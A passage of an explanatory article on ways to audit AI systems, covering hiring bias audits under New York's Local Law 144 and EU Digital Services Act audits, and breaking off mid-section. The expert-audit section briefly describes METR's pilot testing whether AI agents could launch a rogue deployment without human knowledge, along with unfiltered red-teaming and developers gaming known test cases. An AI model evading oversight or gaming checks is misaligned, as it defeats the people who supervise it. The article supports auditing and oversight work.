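# Ways to audit AI systems: documentation reviews, in-depth expert audits, certification labels and public evaluation platforms

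## What is an AI audit, and what are the four ways to do one?

An AI audit is a systematic, evidence-based check of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that others can rely on. Companies and public bodies use AI systems to screen job applicants, flag suspected welfare fraud, choose which videos people see and answer questions in ordinary language. The people affected can seldom check whether a system works or treats them fairly. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, traces the need for audits to this gap in information. A developer usually knows more about a system than the company that buys it, and that company knows more than its customers or its regulator. An auditor with specialist knowledge can examine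 the system on their behalf.

The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and Romans used it for official examinations of oral accounts. Modern financial auditing began in 1844, when the British Parliament made company directors issue audited statements to investors. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, finds models for AI auditing in financial audits, in safety audits of workplaces and aviation, and in the "audit studies" of social science, which are field experiments where researchers vary one characteristic of a person and observe the effect. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than similar ones with black-sounding names. A financial auditor works with the company under examination and mostly aims to reassure, whereas the résumé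 researchers tested employers without their knowledge to look for discrimination. Both kinds of work are now called AI audits, which causes much of the confusion about the term.

Hiring is also a useful example for AI. Suppose a software vendor sells a tool that scores job applications and gives the employer a list of applicants, ranked from highest score to lowest. A large retailer buys the tool, and its applicants never see the list.

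Regulators have audited real tools like this. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, audited makers of AI tools for finding, screening and selecting candidates. The audits ran from August 2023 to May 2024 and produced 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, the National Law Review reported. According to the ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* (2024), the companies had agreed to be audited and accepted every recommendation at least in part. The European Union's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025).

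### Four choices that define an audit

An AI audit can examine a model, a system or a whole organisation. In a hiring tool, the model is the trained component that turns an application into a score. The system is the model plus the software around it, such as the part that extracts text from a CV, the filters and the screen the recruiter looks at. The organisation also includes the people and procedures that decide how the tool is built, tested and sold. The choice matters because faults can occur at any of these levels. Some of the tools in the ICO's audits let recruiters filter out applicants with protected characteristics, according to Mondaq's *AI tools in recruitment key takeaways from the ICO report*. An auditor who tested only the scoring model could have found no fault with such a tool. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this an abstraction error,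 which means examining a part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. They write about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available, and they want auditors to examine the whole company because a model can do harm even if the company only uses it internally.

**Audit criteria** are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) counts laws, formal standards and an organisation's own policies among them in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). For the ranking tool, the criterion might be discrimination law, a technical standard, the retailer's hiring policy, or the vendor's claim that the tool is equally accurate for men and women. The tool could meet one of these and fail another. A good result also means less when the criteria are weak. Brundage and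 colleagues observe that if a vendor promises only that it "thought about safety", confirming the promise proves very little, so they would have auditors apply outside standards as well. According to the DRCF, where no agreed standard exists, an auditor can offer advice but not assurance, which is justified confidence that the auditor's conclusion can be relied on.

Audits differ in who carries them out. In a first-party audit, the vendor checks its own tool. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in using the tool, such as the retailer, checks it. A third-party auditor is independent of the vendor and has no such interest. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the three types this way. Under its definitions, a consultant who works under the vendor's control still counts as first party, even if they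 are from another company.

Many AI researchers define these categories differently. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) classes any auditor under contract to the developer as second party, and only people with no contract, such as journalists, academics and regulators, as third party. An independent certifier that the vendor pays is therefore third party by a standards body's definition but second party by the paper's. The standards also disagree with each other about regulators. ISO/IEC list them among second parties when they act for consumers, while ISO classes statutory and regulatory audits as third party. The workable rule is that a third-party auditor is independent of both the tool's maker and its user. Whether payment from the maker weakens that independence is a separate and important question.

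An auditor can judge only what the vendor chooses to share, what the law requires it to share, and what the auditor can find independently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual scale of auditor access.

- *Black-box access* means that the auditor can put things in and see what comes out. For the ranking tool, the auditor submits pairs of applications that are identical except for the name and compares their places on the list. This is the résumé experiment again, with software in place of the employer.
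- *Grey-box access* adds some internal information. The vendor might show the auditor the numerical score behind each rank. Two near-identical applicants at places 40 and 90 may be a hair apart or far apart, and the ranks alone do not settle which.
- *White-box access* opens the whole model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The auditor can now calculate which phrases in an application pull the score down most, and may come across a penalty for belonging to a women's football club that nobody had thought to test.

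Casper and colleagues add a category separate from this scale, outside-the-box access, which covers source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. With it, an auditor might discover that the ranking tool learned from ten years of the retailer's past hires, most of whom were men. They argue against relying on black-box tests alone because nobody can try every possible job application, so testers must guess which ones will reveal a fault, and their guesses shape the result. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the flaw.

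Papers define these labels differently. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box access. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an evaluation that draws on knowledge of the client, its users and its industry, even though the model itself may be completely closed. A claim of "grey-box testing" is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor lists what the vendor provided.

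### Audit, evaluation, verification and certification

Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, verification and audit, which people often use as synonyms. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. Counting how many women reach the ranking tool's top hundred is an evaluation, and the count alone implies no verdict. *Verification* is confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as the vendor's statement that the tool never reads an applicant's name. In an *audit*, which may include both, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give others assurance that information is accurate or that standards are being met. The level of assurance depends on the evidence, and the same paper proposes a scale for grading it, the AI Assurance Levels.

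*Certification* comes after the checking. ISO/IEC define it as third-party attestation, meaning that an outside body states that the object meets specified requirements. If the vendor issues the statement itself, it is called a declaration. Accreditation is third-party attestation that the certifier is competent and impartial. The certification statement conveys assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it. A *label* is the mark or grade that shows buyers and users the result.

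Some papers define "audit" more narrowly. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses the word only for tests of the technology, and uses "assurance" for those tests combined with a review of the organisation's processes, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires formal access to the system and a definite outcome, such as pass or fail. A newspaper that tests the ranking tool from outside has not audited it under that definition. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) counts journalists, academics and civil-society groups among those who already carry out third-party oversight of algorithms, whether or not they are invited. The broad definition is better for comparing methods, because excluding uninvited auditors would decide in advance how much access an audit needs.

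### Four methods, one ranking tool

In a **documentation-based audit**, the auditor works mainly from material supplied by the auditee, the organisation being audited. The vendor of the ranking tool would send a technical description, its risk assessment, the results of its own bias tests and its policy on human review, and the auditor would check them against the criteria. The DRCF calls this a governance audit. The report would go to whoever asked for it, perhaps the retailer or a regulator, and applicants might see a summary. The auditor would not examine how the tool behaves. They could notice from the file that the vendor never tested accuracy, a weakness the ICO's auditors found in the recruitment market, but they could not learn from it how accurate the tool is. The file may also lack detail, since Verma and colleagues describe an industry in which many developers regard documentation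 as slow and optional.

An **in-depth expert audit** gives specialists access to the tool and to non-public material about it. They would run their own applications through it, check whether the training data are balanced, read the code, find out what goal the model was trained to pursue, and interview the people who built it. This method is the most likely to turn up the ten years of mostly male hires. Because it exposes trade secrets, the vendor's board might receive the full report and the public a redacted version, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for frontier companies. The experts would learn nothing about rival tools, and their findings could age quickly. The DRCF notes that developers update some models weekly or even daily, and that earlier performance figures may not hold after retraining. The same regulators consider a deep technical audit unnecessary in most contexts, given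 the time and staff it takes.

With **certification**, an outside body checks the tool, or the vendor's way of managing it, against a published standard and awards a label if the requirements are met. The vendor prints the label on its sales material, the retailer sees it before buying, and an applicant may see it on the application page. The label covers only the certificate's stated scope, so a certificate for the vendor's management procedures is weak evidence about how the tool ranks women, and one for ranking warehouse staff does not cover ranking nurses. A plain pass mark also doesn't show by how much a tool exceeded the standard.

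A **public evaluation platform** is a standing service that tests many algorithms in the same way and publishes comparable results. (Social-media platforms, which are often audited, are a different thing.) For hiring, it might send the same ten thousand invented applications to a dozen ranking tools, publish their scores together, and repeat the test with each new release. Anyone, including applicants, could look up the scores. The scores would not reflect how the retailer configured its copy of a tool or how often its recruiters overrule the list. The DRCF also notes that tests of inputs and outputs can show that something is wrong but do not generally reveal why or how to fix it.

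These methods overlap a good deal in practice. A certification label always rests on an audit or a test, and is only as thorough as that audit or test. Expert auditors also read documents, which Casper and colleagues value because they help auditors target their tests. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) treats test results as one type of audit evidence, alongside logs, data and development records, so an expert or a certifier could also use a platform's scores. The DRCF suggests that regulators might use output tests as a first step before a technical audit. Mökander likewise regards audits of technology and audits of company processes as complementary, and complains that the researchers who study them seldom talk to each other. The four methods differ in which evidence they mainly rely on and what form the result takes.

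### Five tests for comparing them

- **Depth:** how far the evidence goes beyond the maker's own account, and whether the auditor could find a fault that the maker had missed or hidden.
- **Independence:** whether the auditor can reach an unwelcome conclusion, and publish it, without losing a fee, a future contract or access to the system.
- **Comparability:** whether a reader can set the results for two tools, or for two versions of one tool, side by side.
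- **Cost:** the money, expert time and delay involved, whoever bears them, along with the risk that confidential material leaks.
- **Usefulness to outsiders:** whether an applicant, a buyer or a regulator can obtain the result, understand it and act on it.

A method that does well on one of these often does worse on another. The clearest example is the tradeoff between depth and independence. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that an organisation's own auditors can reach internal documents and data but face doubts about their independence, while outside auditors may have to rely on public data. Depth also makes audits harder to compare, because experts who adapt their investigation to what they find at one company will rarely run exactly the same tests at the next.

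## What does a documentation-based audit check, and how has it worked as law?

A documentation-based audit checks whether an organisation's own records show that it has met the audit criteria. Two laws have led to large numbers of audits that rely heavily on the companies' own material. New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Both laws require companies to publish results, so outsiders can see how the method works when it is compulsory.

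### From the file to an opinion

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* sets out a detailed audit procedure. Khoa Lam and colleagues wrote it while working for BABL AI, a company that sells bias audits under New York's law, so it reflects both practical experience and a commercial interest. The auditor must first turn a law or standard into criteria concrete enough that the evidence either meets them or does not. For the New York law, Lam and colleagues wrote fourteen. Eight concern the bias statistics, such as what counts as a good outcome for an applicant and which groups the company compared. Three cover whether somebody at the company is answerable for bias, and three cover whether the company has assessed the risks of its tool. The law requires only the statistics, but Lam and colleagues added the other six criteria because bias figures are hard to trust if nobody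 at the company is responsible for them or has thought about where bias could arise.

With the criteria settled, an audit of the hiring vendor's ranking tool would run like this:

1. The auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn what the tool does and where it sits in the hiring process.
2. The vendor submits documents for each criterion. For the bias statistics, it might send a description of the data, the results, and its reasons for counting an interview rather than a job offer as success.
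3. The auditor reviews the file, asks for missing papers or for interviews with staff, and forms a preliminary opinion on each criterion.
4. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by examining official communication logs or by watching the vendor's analysts run the bias calculation again.
5. The auditor reaches a final opinion and publishes a report. It states whether the tool met each criterion, the overall outcome and the level of assurance. The vendor may see a draft, but only to point out factual errors or important omissions.

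Auditors can also use one part of the file to test another. Suppose the vendor writes in its risk assessment that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor checking the statistics should ask whether the vendor measured who reaches that page. If it didn't, the evidence has a gap even though every figure in the file may be correct.

Lam and colleagues call this approach indirect verification, because the vendor runs the tests and the auditor judges them. In direct assessment, auditors run the tests themselves. Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification partly because it is more efficient when one organisation may rely on hundreds of algorithms, and partly because auditors may not judge their own tests impartially. The second argument is weaker than the first. Indirect verification separates the tester from the judge, but it leaves the testing to the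 vendor, which has the most to gain from a good result. Lam and colleagues also concede that direct assessment may be the better safeguard against rubber-stamping. An auditor who watches an analyst repeat a calculation can confirm that the data produce the reported number, but can't tell from this which applicants the vendor left out of the data, or which tests it ran and then dropped.

### What is in the file

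A documentation-based audit depends heavily on what the auditee has written down. A *datasheet* records why a dataset was collected, what it contains, how it was cleaned and labelled, and which uses suit it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). A *model card* gives a trained model's intended uses, known limitations and test results, ideally broken down by group. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A *system card* covers the model together with the software and safeguards around it, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish one with each major release. An *impact assessment* identifies who could be harmed, how badly, and what the organisation plans to do about it.

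For the ranking tool, the datasheet should mention the ten years of mostly male hires, and the model card should report how the tool scores women. The impact assessment should explain what happens to a good applicant whom the tool ranks too low.

Unlike these, a *safety case* is an argument. It sets out a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and defence industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments for advanced AI into four kinds. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to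 be safe. This structure lets an auditor challenge a specific step. If a developer claims that its model cannot help a novice build a weapon and supports this with failed attempts, the auditor can ask how hard the testers tried. The developer has to answer again for each more capable model.

The structure does not protect against an author who has already decided on the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" and had missed the hazard.

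Companies wrote many of these documents for internal use before outsiders asked to see them. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues published a framework for a company's own auditors. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) lists its stages as scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing, reflection and a post-audit phase. An outside auditor can build on that work, which is one reason a documentation-based audit is comparatively cheap and easy to repeat. The documents also cover things that no test of outputs can show, such as who approved the release, what objections they heard, and whether the person responsible for bias had the power to change the product. This gives legislators a reason to favor documentation, and the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation.

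The weakness is that the organization being audited writes the evidence, and can write very little. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a Stanford-led study, scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose to the public. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, though the fall partly reflects changes to the indicators and the addition of new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the models after release. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement might see documents that the public cannot, but an auditor with only a typical developer's public documents would lack the information for more than half of the indicators.

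### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The employer must also notify applicants.

The central statistic is the **impact ratio**, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and the tool advances 30 of the women and 50 of the men, for selection rates of 30% and 50%. Dividing each group's rate by the highest rate gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6 for women. US employment regulators have long used a four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The women's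 ratio falls below that threshold, though the threshold is a rule of thumb rather than the legal definition of discrimination.

A ranking tool scores people instead of selecting them, so the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. That share may have little to do with how an employer uses the tool. If the retailer interviews only the top hundred of five thousand applicants, women could score above the median as often as men and still get very few of the interviews.

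Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 complies as long as it publishes the figure and meets the law's other duties, although it may face a claim under separate discrimination laws. Publishing the figures was meant to help applicants avoid biased tools and to push employers towards better ones.

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, tested whether job applicants could find employers' audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Students often used up the 30 minutes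 after clicking through 17 or more pages. Since they did not submit applications, they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The retailer could say that its recruiters give the ranking and the CV equal weight, and conclude that it needs no audit, while a competitor with identical software might need one. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is out of scope, or is ignoring the law. The study's title refers to this problem. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

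Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios in the *Null Compliance* sample, or about 2%, were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. An employer can reasonably fear that a bad ratio will be used against it in court, while the city's maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day comes to at most $547,500 a year. Employers therefore have a clear incentive to withhold bad results, and the evidence fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

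*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found less favorable results. The researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The two studies' results are closer than they seem, because one report can contain dozens of ratios and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%. The larger study's sample was also more recent.

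They also found that many of the ratios rest on incomplete data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and auditors left those people out of the calculation. Suppose the earlier example, in which 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advanced, also had 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 30 out of 120, or 25%, and their impact ratio would be 0.5. If all 20 were women whom the tool advanced, the rate would be 50 out of 120, or about 42%, and the ratio would be 0.83. The true ratio behind the published 0.6 could therefore be anywhere from 0.5, a severe disparity, to 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule.

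Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8, though they acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty for a document an employer may present as proof of fairness.

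Some audits had little connection to the tool's actual use. The law lets auditors use invented "test data" when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number function, so every group would score about the same no matter how the tool treated them. Employers may also pool their data with data from other companies that use the same software, so the retailer could publish an audit that included few or none of its own applicants.

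The city has done little to correct any of this. New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied on complaints from applicants, who seldom know that a tool has assessed them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, criticised how it handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the 17 may not be violations, because the Comptroller's staff faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. DCI Consulting's *NY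 State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. DCI carries out bias audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement.

### The largest platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is broader. It regulates online services rather than AI, but those services depend on algorithms that recommend, rank and remove content. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with many duties, from handling complaints to assessing "systemic risks" such as threats to elections or to children. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must recommend improvements for either of the last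 two.

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024, and three large accounting and consulting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had carried out 17 of them (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). The firms used methods from financial auditing. In a control-based test, the auditor checks that the company has a suitable internal procedure and follows it. In a substantive test, the auditor checks the results directly, for instance by tracing what happened to a sample of user complaints. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that most auditors used a mixture in the second round, although many reports did not specify which test was used for which duty. At Zalando, an online clothing shop, the auditors never considered the company's internal controls sufficient on their own. DSA audits therefore involve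 more than reading documents, at least for the duties that auditors can check against individual cases.

Every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact (2026). In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Stripchat, a pornographic video service, received a fully positive one, Snapchat a positive one with comments, and Facebook and Instagram none. KPMG also counted the opinions on individual duties, and only 6% of those were negative, down from 11% the year before. A company can therefore comply with nearly every duty and still receive a negative overall opinion. The overall opinions are also hard to compare, because auditors responded differently to open investigations by the European Commission, which enforces the law. X received no negative opinion on any single duty, but its auditor gave a negative overall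 opinion because of the number of open investigations. At Facebook and Instagram, open investigations led the auditors to give no overall opinion.

Auditors were most useful where the law is specific. For example, platforms must promptly tell users what they decided about a complaint and how to challenge the decision, and 43% of the second-round reports contained a negative opinion on compliance with this duty. That finding is concrete enough for a company to act on, and it concerns a service that many people use.

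The duties on systemic risk are much vaguer, and Albert found that first-round auditors mostly checked procedures. They looked at whether a platform had a documented process, whether it had matched each risk to a countermeasure, and whether its paperwork was consistent. For example, platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before they launch it. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but none of them reported that a particular feature had missed a required assessment. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some of the benchmarks for compliance came from the platforms themselves. An auditor who accepts such a benchmark can establish only that the platform met its own standard.

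KPMG, one of the auditors, also says that the systemic-risk duties leave too much to interpretation and that auditors need more guidance. It reports that platforms' methods for assessing risk matured in the second year. The campaign group Liberties compared the risk reports themselves and found "no meaningful evolution" in how platforms describe and address threats to elections and public debate. Both findings can be right, because a company can improve its process for writing a risk assessment, and satisfy its auditor, without changing the assessment's content on elections.

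Auditors have found it hard to check even the figures that platforms publish about themselves, which ought to be the easiest part of the job for an accounting firm. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the audit reports of nineteen services and found significant problems in how auditors verified these transparency data.

The most serious gap is in audits of platforms already under suspicion. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised auditors to withhold an opinion, in many cases, on any duty the Commission was already investigating. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects the firms also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, auditors withheld opinions on systemic risk at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Auditors should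 not claim more confidence than their evidence supports, but the Commission will usually have some evidence that an auditor lacks, and the law still calls for an independent opinion.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only firm to issue negative opinions on systemic-risk duties. FTI reported that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms and advertising affected those risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but had not produced it. X declined to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law requires. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation, the same subjects FTI had criticized. Changing auditors is legal, and some European audit rules require it periodically.

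FTI has been able to remain critical elsewhere. The third round of reports began to appear in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub could ignore that opinion, as it had ignored the first.

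General-purpose AI is now entering the same system. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, will need yearly independent audits. The auditors will have to decide what a "systemic risk" is for a chatbot, with even less precedent than they had for social media.

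### Audit-washing, and what the records are good for

Critics of documentation-based audits often accuse them of "audit-washing". The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term for inadequate audits that give false assurance, so that a company gets credit for good conduct without doing the work. Its clearest example is a privacy assessment of Google. The US Federal Trade Commission often settles cases on condition that the company hires an outside assessor, and Google's assessor measured the company against its own goals. The assessment Google submitted suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period, and some of the rulings suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

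An honest and critical audit can also fail to force change. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a civil rights lawyer. Their 89-page final report in 2020 harshly criticised the company's handling of hate speech and election misinformation. Facebook promised to adopt more of the recommendations, but not all, and nobody could compel it to adopt them. The German Marshall Fund observes that the auditors were independent, but the company had no set standard to meet and faced no penalty for falling short.

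New York shows signs of the same problem. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor who wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of that audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone. Lam and colleagues, who sell such audits, warn that little prevents auditors from competing to be the easiest to pass. The charge of audit-washing is therefore well founded for some of these audits, especially those that give readers a verdict without the evidence behind it.

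The best reply is that even a poor audit leaves a record that other people can examine later. Under Local Law 144, for example, the city made employers publish selection rates and, where known, the numbers of missing applicants. Gerchick and colleagues used these figures to calculate how far the published ratios might be from the truth, which the original auditors had not done. FTI's report on X also remains public after FTI's departure, and an investigator who reads it will know which assessment to ask for. Such records can also help expert auditors find the right part of a system to examine, and they make it harder for a company to change its account of what it knew.

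This defence works only if the records contain real evidence and survive. In New York, some employers and auditors erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared while Gerchick and colleagues were still checking their data. For 86% of the audits, they could not find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose it. They recommend that employers send every audit to a central public archive, in a machine-readable format, with a version number for the tool. In Europe, the news site Tech Policy Press has built a searchable library of DSA risk assessments and audits, with page references to the original documents. Scott and Jahangir, who used it for their review, caution that these reports do not establish whether the companies are keeping users safe.

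## How is an in-depth expert audit carried out?

In an in-depth expert audit, specialists check the claims in a company's documents by running their own tests and examining unpublished code, data and records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes one such audit in unusual detail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, ran it as a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

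### From contract to report

The work starts with a contract that settles which systems and risks the auditors will examine, against which criteria, and what they may see and publish. METR's pilot examined whether the AI agents that the four companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, describes a narrower job, in which outsiders confirm a developer's own evaluations or claims "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen the scope when they find something unexpected, because a company can meet the terms of a narrow audit and leave serious risks unexamined. They also recommend pre-registration, a scientific practice in which investigators write down their questions, measures and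 pass marks before they see any results. For example, the ranking tool's auditors might commit in advance to failing it if changing only an applicant's name moves more than one applicant in a hundred by ten places.

Next, the vendor has to give the auditors access without losing control of its secrets. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do it. The auditors can work on the vendor's machines at its offices. They can use a research interface that runs their analyses on the model's internals but does not let them copy the model. Or the vendor can give them a mock model and mock data to develop their tests on, then run those tests on the real system. This last option leaks the least, but the auditors have to trust the vendor to run the right test on the right model. In METR's pilot, each company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text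 a model writes while it works through a problem), and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

The auditors do most of their reading before they test. If the people who labelled the training data came from one narrow group, the auditors know which biases to test for. If the vendor has already tested for sex discrimination, they can spend more time on age discrimination. Auditors can also find problems in the data itself. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. METR reports that when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

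Auditors often begin testing by rerunning a sample of the company's own evaluations to check that it did them as described, and then run tests of their own. For a general-purpose model, they also want a version without its safety filters, to see how bad things could get if the filters failed. Brundage and colleagues would keep some loosely structured red-teaming alongside the planned tests, with people deliberately trying to make the system misbehave, because a fixed list of tests won't uncover a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

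Interviews help auditors find out whether staff follow the written procedures. For example, if the vendor's policy is to block a release after a bad result on a bias test, an auditor would ask the engineers, as well as their managers, whether that has ever happened.

The company then sees a draft and can point out errors and omissions, as in a documentation-based audit. Brundage and colleagues would also let the company respond to preliminary conclusions, and have the auditors record its objections and how they dealt with them. METR sent the four companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response.

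The companies had more influence earlier in the process. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. Until it gave that approval, a company could leave the pilot without a public announcement. METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Allowing companies to leave unannounced is the most serious of these concessions, because the public could not have distinguished a company that withdrew after reading its private report from one that never took part.

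The final report usually has a full version and a redacted one. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor state that the public summary is fair, and that disputes over redactions go to arbitration. Auditors can also change their opinions after publication. METR (2026) posted both the original and an updated version of its review of Anthropic's risk report, with an appendix on the differences.

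### What each level of access adds

With black-box access, auditors can prove that a fault exists by producing it. Proving that a fault is absent is much harder, and a little arithmetic shows how much harder. Suppose a system fails on a proportion *p* of its inputs. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

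(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Running 3,000 tests without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 0.1%. A tool that ranks a million applications a year could pass all 3,000 tests and still mishandle nearly a thousand applications a year. Ruling out failure rates above one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

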